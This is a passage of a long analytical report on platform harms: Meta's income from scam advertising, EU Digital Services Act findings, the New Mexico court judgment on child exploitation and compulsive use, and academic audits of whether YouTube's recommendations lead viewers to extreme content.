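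Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that it thought carried higher legal risk. The allowance was less than 4% of that, although it applied to one team and other parts of the company also removed advertisements. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and staff wrote that its income from the riskier scams almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Executives chose to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods gradually, aiming to cut it from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

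Meta had shown with Chinese advertisers that it could act faster. Chinese companies cannot advertise on Facebook to people in China, but they spent over $18 billion in 2024 advertising to people elsewhere. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned advertising. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Then, after what a document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

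Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The documents do not establish exactly what Zuckerberg decided. Fraudsters adapted, and new agencies brought in prohibited advertisements, but Meta had also withdrawn a measure that was working. In May 2025 staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

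### Scams that regulators could not find

Anyone can search Meta's advertisements by keyword in its Ad Library. In 2024 Meta learned that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well it was tackling scams. It feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements that came up from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, they had gone four days without finding any fraudulent advertisements. A Japanese legislator said publicly that such advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries.

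Stone argued that this was not misleading, because Meta was removing real scams and fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect people who would otherwise have seen those advertisements. But once staff had cleaned up the searches that regulators used, the results no longer indicated how much fraud remained under other keywords. Burnat and Davidson's model shows how a platform can pass a safety audit without reducing harm. Meta did reduce some harm in Japan, but the search results overstated the reduction.

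### Whether verifying advertisers works

Advertiser verification requires a business to prove its identity before a platform will run its advertisements. Without it, a fraudster banned by Meta can open a new account. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been nearly $8 billion in 2024. The documents describe its policy as "reactive only", meaning it would accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

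Taiwan did require verification, and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and Meta complied. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over a year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But the ministry counted only particular kinds of fraud. Taiwan had also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting portal, so the falls cannot be attributed to verification alone.

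Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. When an advertisement was rejected in one country, Meta's software redirected it to the advertiser's other target countries, where the advertiser could still spend its full budget. Staff wrote that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would be too. They concluded that verification would mostly move fraud to other countries unless Meta enforced it globally. Reuters gives no figure for how much harm moved, so the worldwide reduction is unknown.

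Even global verification would have gaps. Consultants hired by Meta found that fraudsters in China used stolen accounts and AI-generated identity documents. Horwitz had placed the test advertisements through accounts rented from intermediaries for $30 or less each. Google has verified over 90% of its advertisers, and a Meta review of online forums for fraudsters concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms. But consumer groups found widespread financial scams on Google, as well as on Meta and TikTok, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*.

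Meta now plans to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. It told The Record that low-risk businesses would make up the rest and that verification works best within a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Amin added that some advertisers may be unable to prove their identity. The remaining 10% would still be worth well over $10 billion a year, more than Meta earned from high-risk scams, so the plan's effect depends on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

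### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Its investigators found millions of these advertisements, which EU users had seen billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual risk assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also found that Meta had done too little to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and had given users inadequate tools for reporting them.

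This is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half in user reports, unless the decline was smaller in Europe or user reports are a poor measure of fraud. The Commission's announcement includes no yearly figures to resolve this. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, says that Meta rejected nearly 43% of the advertisements its researchers had flagged as illegal, which suggests that reporting remained unreliable.

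The Commission wants Meta to assess the risk properly and proposes several ways to reduce it:

- Meta could establish who is behind each advertisement, for instance through verification.
- Users could get an easy way to report large numbers of suspected scams.
- Meta could exchange warning signs with banks and other trusted organisations before a fraud spreads.
- Human reviewers could get better training and more resources, alongside better automatic detection.

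The finding is not final. Meta can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding and points to the 159 million advertisements it removed, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. A fine of that size would reverse the 2024 calculation by Meta's staff that penalties would cost less than the scams brought in.

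## Court and regulatory findings: child exploitation, compulsive use and what could be ordered

A fine only makes a harm more expensive for a company, but courts and regulators can also order the company to change its product. In 2026 several of them had to work out which changes they could require. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court gave the most detailed answer in its 6 August judgment against Meta.

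New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. At the first trial, a jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who would not have used the platforms if properly informed, so the number of violations does not measure how many children were harmed. WTOP (2026) reported that Meta disagreed with the verdict and would appeal. In October, a judge in a separate New Mexico case about privacy on Facebook ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

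At the second trial, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close or make something else. The judge accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Lubin, who testified in the case as an expert, wrote in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026) that no court had previously found a social media platform to have caused a public nuisance.

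### How account recommendations connect predators with children

Facebook and Instagram recommend accounts as well as posts. A simple method is to treat two accounts as similar if they share many followers, then suggest each account to the other's followers. In the invented example below, A and B are 14-year-old gymnasts, and similarity is the number of people who follow both girls divided by the number who follow at least one.

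| Stage | Follow A | Follow B | Follow both | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 ÷ 160 = 12.5% |
| After 20 more of A's followers accept the suggestion to follow B | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 ÷ 160 = 25% |

The software makes the same calculation whether the shared followers are other gymnasts or men looking for young girls. The suggestion is useful when they are gymnasts, but when they are these men, the software does part of their search for them, and each man who accepts a suggestion makes the software more likely to offer it to the next.

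Meta's real systems use many more signals, but the judge found that they have this effect. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", even if the interest is little girls.

Meta's staff had known this for years. In June 2019 they documented tests in which users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts, along with photographs of teenagers. In the same document they wrote that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections".

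The 26% is harder to interpret because the judgment does not give the share of teenagers among the accounts that Meta recommended to other adults. It can also cover only the groomers Meta had identified. The 80% comes from a chat message, without the calculation behind it, and some of those adults might have found the same children by searching. Even so, the 80% figure concerns how adults reached children, which outsiders can rarely observe, and it identifies a single feature that Meta could have restricted.

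Outside investigators found related problems on Instagram before New Mexico sued. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, working with researchers at Stanford and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported that hashtag searches led people to accounts selling sexual material involving children. After a test account viewed one such seller, Instagram recommended others. Meta set up a task force and blocked thousands of hashtags. When the Journal repeated its tests later that year, Instagram's search was suggesting slight variations on blocked terms. The Journal used too few test accounts to establish how common such recommendations are, but its tests did show that they continued after Meta blocked individual terms.

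The judge concluded that the most significant harm in grooming and sextortion (threatening to publish a victim's intimate images) comes from recommending connections between adults and adolescents. The order therefore leaves out WhatsApp, which does not recommend people. But stopping Meta's recommendations would not end these crimes, because the state's own witness identified Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion.

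### Compulsive use and the question of cause

New Mexico also argued that Meta had designed its platforms to be hard to stop using. In 2018, Meta's staff described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". A slide from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time on the app. By August 2022, staff estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be asleep.

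These documents are good evidence that Meta knew some teenagers were struggling to stop. They do not show how many would have been healthier if Instagram had been designed differently. The state relied mainly on experts for that. One of them, Zachary Ward, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils and reviewed the medical literature. Ward estimated that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That is one in ten of all children that age. These figures imply that nearly half of all children that age had at least one concern, so the category is broad.

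A calculation with invented numbers shows what such an estimate depends on.

| Group | Teenagers | With symptoms of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| Other users | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Suppose that frequent users would have had the same 20% rate if they had used social media less. Then 120 of them would have had symptoms anyway, and social media accounts for the other 60, or 23% of all 260 cases. Now suppose that unhappy teenagers also turn to social media more, so that frequent users would have had a rate of 27% even with less use. Social media then accounts for only 18 cases, or 7%, although the survey results are the same.

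Ward adjusted for other differences between pupils, but only for those the survey recorded. A survey from a single year also cannot show whether the distress or the heavy use came first. Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, partly addressed this by testifying that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression. She added that people in experiments who cut down become less lonely and less depressed. Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish cause. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including the testimony of a psychiatrist who treats children in New Mexico.

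The judge acknowledged that genes, family, poverty, violence and underfunded schools also affect young people's mental health, and that YouTube and TikTok are more popular with teenagers than Instagram. This did not clear Meta legally, because a cause must contribute significantly to the harm but need not be the only explanation. A company that injures vulnerable people also cannot escape liability by arguing that healthier people would have suffered less. However, the judge reduced the payment to reflect other companies' responsibility.

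The trial record is strong on what Meta knew and when, because lawyers can question executives under oath about the company's own documents. It is weaker on how much harm Meta caused, because the "substantial contributing factor" standard sets no numerical threshold and most of the statistics concerned social media as a whole. Unlike scientists, a court also can't wait for a better study and must decide on the evidence it has.

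In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. Jurors in such a case can examine one person's life closely, but nobody can observe how it would have gone without the apps, and we cannot infer from the verdict how many other users have a similar history.

### What the judge ordered and refused

The table sets the main parts of the New Mexico order beside requests that the judge turned down.

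| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with adults | Meta may not recommend minors' accounts to adults or let adults message minors they are not connected to | A ban on end-to-end encryption on Facebook |
| Time | No push notifications to minors at night or in school hours, and at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together | Limits on autoplay and infinite scroll |
| Ranking | Warnings about "rabbit holes" and instructions for resetting recommendations | Any change to the design of the algorithms |
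| Age | Better age prediction, and proof of age from users who Meta thinks are under 13 | Requiring the youngest users to get identification or a judge's ruling on their age |
| Money | $567 million, for the state to spend over five years | A 15-year programme |
| Oversight | Progress reports twice a year | An independent monitor |

The $567 million is in addition to the jury's $375 million and goes into a fund, with $420 million set aside for treatment. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, reported that Meta's stock fell by half a percent. Meta takes in about $567 million in a day, so the changes to the product probably matter more to the company than the payment.

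Some of those changes affect only a few users. The limit of 90 hours a month is about three hours a day, so it would not affect a teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram. The heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month, and the limit would cut their use by more than a third. The ban on notifications affects far more people. It applies from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. every day and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from existing contacts.

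The ban on recommending minors' accounts is the most direct response to the 2019 and 2020 documents, and it is easy to state and check. The model may still predict that an adult would engage with a child's account, but Meta must discard the suggestion. The ban only works if Meta knows who is a child. The filter may miss an adult who claims to be 15 or a 15-year-old who claims to be 20.

The judge called age verification the key to making the platforms safe but ordered less than the state wanted. Meta would need data from children under 13 to train a more accurate age classifier, and a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, restricts the collection of that data. The judge therefore adopted Meta's own proposals, describing them as "far from ideal or sufficient". They include trying to build, within two years, a model that predicts whether a user is under 13.

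Many of the protections already existed. The judge found that Meta had made "significant improvements" for adolescents during the litigation, and barred the company from weakening them without permission while the order is in force. The lawsuit may have prompted the improvements, but the timing alone does not prove it. Four years passed between the 2019 tests and the lawsuit, and another two and a half before the judgment.

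The order covers only New Mexico. PBS reports that Meta could use internet addresses to identify users there, which should work reasonably well. Meta's obligations last five years, and that period pauses during any appeal if the company posts a bond.

### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

The judge agreed with New Mexico that algorithmic recommendations can draw users into harmful feedback loops, but granted no relief on how Meta designs its algorithms, for three reasons.

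New Mexico's requests were too imprecise. The judge called them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Narayanan, who wrote the Knight Institute essay on recommendation algorithms, had testified that Meta could give more weight to safety, ask users more often what they value and measure benefits over longer periods. These are real alternatives, but a court must be able to tell whether a company has complied. Checking whether a feed gives enough weight to well-being is much harder than checking whether it has recommended a child's account to an adult.

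Meta was also the only company in court. Its competitors use autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations too, and the judge thought restricting Meta alone could damage it unreasonably. Users could also move to platforms the order did not cover, and the judge predicted they would if only Meta imposed strict age checks. The judge considered industry-wide rules a matter for the legislature and the executive.

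The remaining reason was that an order about the algorithms would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference. The judge held that Section 230 did not shield Meta from liability, because the state was suing over the company's own features. But an order about the algorithms would directly change how Meta displays other people's posts.

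Meta was liable for harm that its ranking helped cause, but it could continue to rank by engagement. The judge ordered disclosure instead. Minors must see a link to safety information at least once a week, and new users under 18 must see an information screen every day for their first 30 days. Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws limit what his office can do to protect children online, according to News From The States.

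### Can design be separated from content?

Critics of design liability object that it regulates speech indirectly. They argue that endless scrolling and autoplay would not keep teenagers awake without posts that interest them, and that any harm a feed causes comes through those posts, which are mostly lawful speech by other people. They warn that a company that can be sued over the effects of its feed will remove or hide lawful posts about sad or sensitive subjects, including posts from people looking for support.

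Courts have replied that some harms do not depend on what a user posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the New Mexico judge relied on, a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the plaintiffs blamed Snapchat's own design for encouraging dangerous driving. A notification at 3 a.m. can wake a child whatever it says, and a predator can exploit a recommended contact even if the child has posted only holiday photographs.

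This reply works well for notifications and account recommendations, but less well for a video feed, where the content matters a great deal. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the judge also cited, a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's software promoted a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect the company. But if a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can invoke the First Amendment. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as protected expression, but left open whether this extends to software that responds only to how users behave.

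California's SB 976, a law signed in 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor a feed based on the minor's past behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block this rule across the board, but it did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because that requirement restricted a particular kind of content. Litigation over the law has continued since. The New Mexico judge did nearly the opposite, leaving the feed alone and ordering Meta to hide like counts, which the judge considered only loosely connected with content. American courts have not yet settled which features count as design and which as speech.

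### Europe's challenge to engagement ranking

The European Commission enforces the DSA, a law written for this purpose, which requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against systemic risks. The Commission can apply the same duties to competing companies, so it avoids part of the New Mexico judge's problem. But its findings on design are preliminary, like its December finding on scam advertisements, and no company yet has to change its ranking because of them.

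In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

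In July, the European Commission followed with similar preliminary findings about Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. Two weeks later, the Commission objected that TikTok can recommend public posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

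The November finding about TikTok goes further because it concerns the ranking itself. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok's For You feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the result "rabbit holes", which can harm users when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials said they knew of no other regulator that had brought such a case.

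Investigators excluded videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's rules. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they analysed about 20,000 others, including "what I eat in a day" videos. Officials argued that such a video may be harmless when seen once but damaging after hundreds of repetitions. Cases like this are the hardest for platforms' usual form of reactive correction, because a classifier that checks one video at a time will flag nothing for removal.

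TikTok has tried to correct the problem with "dispersion", software meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. If it limited such videos to one in five, a user who watches 300 videos a day could still see 60 of them. TikTok does not publish the actual limit. The Commission found that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

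In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok rated the risks of online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok supported the lower rating partly with the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works.

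TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but comparing this group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure, which the risk assessment does not show.

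TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence before any final decision. The public can check much less, and outside researchers cannot repeat the tests, because the Commission is keeping its methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. Meta's clean-up of the searches that Japanese regulators used shows why the Commission would want this secrecy.

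The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. As with survey answers, the software would then have far less data to learn from. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would make part of this idea a general rule by prohibiting platforms from recommending content to children solely on the basis of engagement. Most large platforms already use other signals as well, so they could argue that they don't rely "solely" on engagement and need not change anything.

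## Outside audits: do recommendations lead people to extreme or harmful material?

The Commission has kept its tests of TikTok secret, but academic researchers publish theirs. They have studied YouTube especially closely, mostly to find out whether its recommendations lead people from ordinary videos to extremist ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube says that recommendations account for about 70% of the time people spend watching. It has repeatedly changed what it recommends, so an audit describes only the recommendations as they were when researchers tested them.

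### YouTube's fixes, 2012 to 2019

Ranking by clicks brought YouTube a surge in views in 2011, but according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, users often hopped between videos instead of finishing long ones. In March 2012 the company began to favour suggested videos that kept people watching, and it later did the same in search. YouTube described the result as "less clicking, more watching".

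Watch time was also a flawed measure, because a conspiracy theory can hold someone's attention for an hour. YouTube later added likes, dislikes and survey answers to the ranking. When viewers complained of endless cookie videos after watching a single recipe, YouTube drew recommendations from a wider range of topics. Fortune (2019) reported in April that YouTube was also planning a measure of "quality watch time". The measure might limit videos popular with small, active communities with extreme views, but the company had not decided how it would work.

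Other fixes were meant to protect children. In 2017 journalists reported on disturbing videos that used familiar cartoon characters to attract children. YouTube has been refining a classifier to protect minors since about then, according to its *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019). In February 2019 Wired found popular videos with comment sections full of paedophiles' remarks. Disney, Nestlé and other advertisers withdrew, according to KTVU's *YouTube updates policy to ban unaccompanied kids from live-streaming*, and YouTube disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors.

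Disabling comments did not change YouTube's recommendations. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that YouTube had been suggesting videos of partly clothed children to users who had watched sexual material. Like Meta's account suggestions, these recommendations were based on what people had engaged with before. YouTube then limited recommendations of videos that showed minors in "risky situations", although the videos broke no rules. According to WeRSM's *Children won't be able to go live on YouTube without adult supervision*, YouTube would not stop recommending videos of children altogether because this would hurt creators who depend on recommendations.

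In January 2019, two months after Zuckerberg's note about posts that nearly break the rules, YouTube announced the fix that matters most for the radicalisation debate. It would demote such "borderline" videos, along with harmful misinformation such as promotions of miracle cures. Up to nine outside evaluators rated each video in a sample, and YouTube trained classifiers on their ratings. People could still find the demoted videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers might still see them recommended.

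By June 2019, views of this material from recommendations in the United States had fallen by over 50%, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019). In December the company reported a 70% fall in watch time. A footnote to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that this figure compares four weeks in September and October with January. It covers only American viewers and recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

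Because of those limits, total viewing of borderline videos can fall by much less than 70%. Suppose people watch 100 hours of these videos, including 30 hours that come from recommendations of channels they don't subscribe to. A 70% fall removes 21 of those 30 hours. The other 70 hours, which come from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, are unaffected, so total viewing falls by 21%. The 70% figure also leaves out borderline videos that YouTube's classifier missed.

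### Three ways to audit a recommender

Researchers have used three main designs to study the effect of recommendations.

| Design | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts, or "sock puppets" | What YouTube offers an account with a known viewing history | What a person would choose from the offer |
| Panels of real users who share their browsing records | What people watch | Usually what YouTube offered them, and what they would have watched without it |
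| Paired accounts, which start with the same real person's history and then diverge | The difference between the person's own path and one that follows recommendations alone | What the person would have watched if YouTube made no recommendations |

An example with invented numbers shows why pairing helps. Suppose that 20% of the videos a person watches next come from far-right channels. A test account with the same history that only follows recommendations gets 12%, and one with a centrist history gets 1%. A researcher who had only the test accounts would find that YouTube gives far-right viewers 12 times as much far-right material as centrists, which looks like radicalisation. But this person would have watched less far-right material by following only the recommendations, 12% instead of 20%.

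### What YouTube offers to test accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 test accounts. Each account played 100 political videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

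The training clearly affected what YouTube recommended. The top video on the homepage was very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts and very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts. But following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts.

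In the audit, the share of recommendations from "problematic" channels did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. But the share remained small, and the label is broad. The researchers used existing lists of 4,150 channels, whose categories include "Socialist" and "Religious Conservative" as well as "QAnon" and "White Identitarian".

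*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". It based this on shifts of 0.05 and 0.06 on the same scale. The published paper describes only slightly smaller shifts as substantively small, so the conclusion changed much more than the measurements.

### What people watch

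Panel data show a different pattern. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In an average month, about 0.05% of them watched political news mainly on far-right channels. Far-right videos took up 0.17% of all viewing time on YouTube in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019.

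Far-right videos did not become more common as YouTube sessions went on, even in sessions of 20 videos or more, as we would expect if recommendations were pulling people towards the far right. About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, and 41% came from other websites. For mainstream left-leaning channels, 40% of views came directly after another YouTube video. People who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites elsewhere.

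These browsing records do not include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded these with a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. They followed 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020 and counted visits to extremist channels and to "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel.

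Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15% watched something from an alternative one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is equivalent to about seven people in this sample, too few to reveal much about what heavy viewers have in common. More than half the views of both types of channel came from people who subscribed to the channel they were watching.

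Chen and colleagues also defined the "rabbit hole" strictly, as following a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel that was more extreme than the current one, without subscribing to it or to any other channel of that type. Such events made up 0.01% of all video visits, but 3% of participants experienced at least one. That could be as many as a fifth of those who watched these channels at all. Three percent of American adults would be more than seven million people, though a single visit does not radicalise anyone by itself.

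### Why test accounts drift and people mostly don't

A test account that follows recommendations blindly has no interests to guide its choices. If YouTube offers 20 videos, two of them from the far right, an account that picks at random chooses a far-right video 10% of the time. A centrist who finds each of those two a twentieth as appealing as any of the others chooses one about 0.6% of the time. The difference grows because each choice affects the next set of recommendations.

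*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulated 600 users and 600 videos, with a recommender that suggested whatever similar users had watched. When new users started with one far-right video and then chose at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. But when users chose according to their tastes, they watched no more far-right material on average than they would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

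The simulated software had no information about politics. Its recommendations drifted towards the far left and far right because those videos had small, devoted audiences, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that videos about Japanese carpentry could spread in the same way. Their model shows that the conflicting findings can both be true, but it assumes that users' tastes never change. If a few far-right videos give someone a taste for more, choosing what to watch may eventually lead them to the same videos as clicking on recommendations at random.

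Researchers can test the explanation on the real site by comparing paired accounts. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from early 2023 that used the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom had watched a lot of far-right material. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

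On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos than the real users had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. The standard deviation of partisan scores across videos was 0.08.

The researchers also switched accounts with a far-right watch history to mostly mainstream videos. Far-right suggestions nearly vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A person watching five videos a day would need about a week to clear the sidebar and more than two weeks to clear the homepage.

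This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not push committed viewers further to the extreme, but it does not fully separate people's preferences from the software's influence. The person's own viewing history came from using YouTube, so earlier recommendations had already affected it. The experiment shows what happens when someone lets the recommender make every choice, but not what that person would have watched on a site without one.

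### Whether the 2019 demotion explains the difference

The data from both the paired accounts and Chen and colleagues' panel were collected after YouTube demoted borderline videos. Recommendations may have been more dangerous earlier, but outside researchers cannot test this because they would need to run the same accounts on the 2018 version of YouTube, which no longer exists. YouTube could have kept a random group of users on the old ranking, as Facebook did when it withheld some quality signals from part of its audience.

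The main surviving evidence is the record of what people watched. Three of the four years in the large panel came before the demotion, and the data showed no drift within sessions. This counts against the idea that YouTube routinely drew people to the far right until 2019 and then stopped. But 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, so they could not show drift. About a fifth of the videos, including all those from the conspiracy site Infowars, had also become unavailable before the researchers could label them, so their politics had to be estimated with a classifier.

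A slower influence would be harder to detect. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2017 because YouTube recommended it would appear in the 2020 data as a subscriber who sought it out. Chen and colleagues found that people who had expressed strong hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched far more of these channels two years later, but those attitudes could also have come partly from earlier viewing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also notes that the subscription evidence does not rule out that recommendations helped to first expose people to such channels.

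Demand is also a weaker defence for some harms than for others. If the worry is that YouTube creates extremists, it matters a great deal that most viewers already wanted the videos. But when YouTube collected videos of children for people with a sexual interest in children, the danger came from existing demand. Extremist channels fall between these cases. When Chen and colleagues' participants watched a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to another video from an alternative channel. These recommendations may convert few people, but they help the channels keep an audience and earn advertising money. The 2019 demotion was never meant to stop recommendations to subscribers, who make up most of that audience.

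### Newer evidence and language models

Hardly any of this evidence describes the recommender systems of late 2026. The most recent paired accounts are almost four years old, and none of these audits covers TikTok, Instagram or X. The Commission's finding about TikTok's "rabbit holes" does concern a current system. Bekavac and Mayer's reading of X's 2025 code shows how X ranked a post, but not where its recommendations led people over months.

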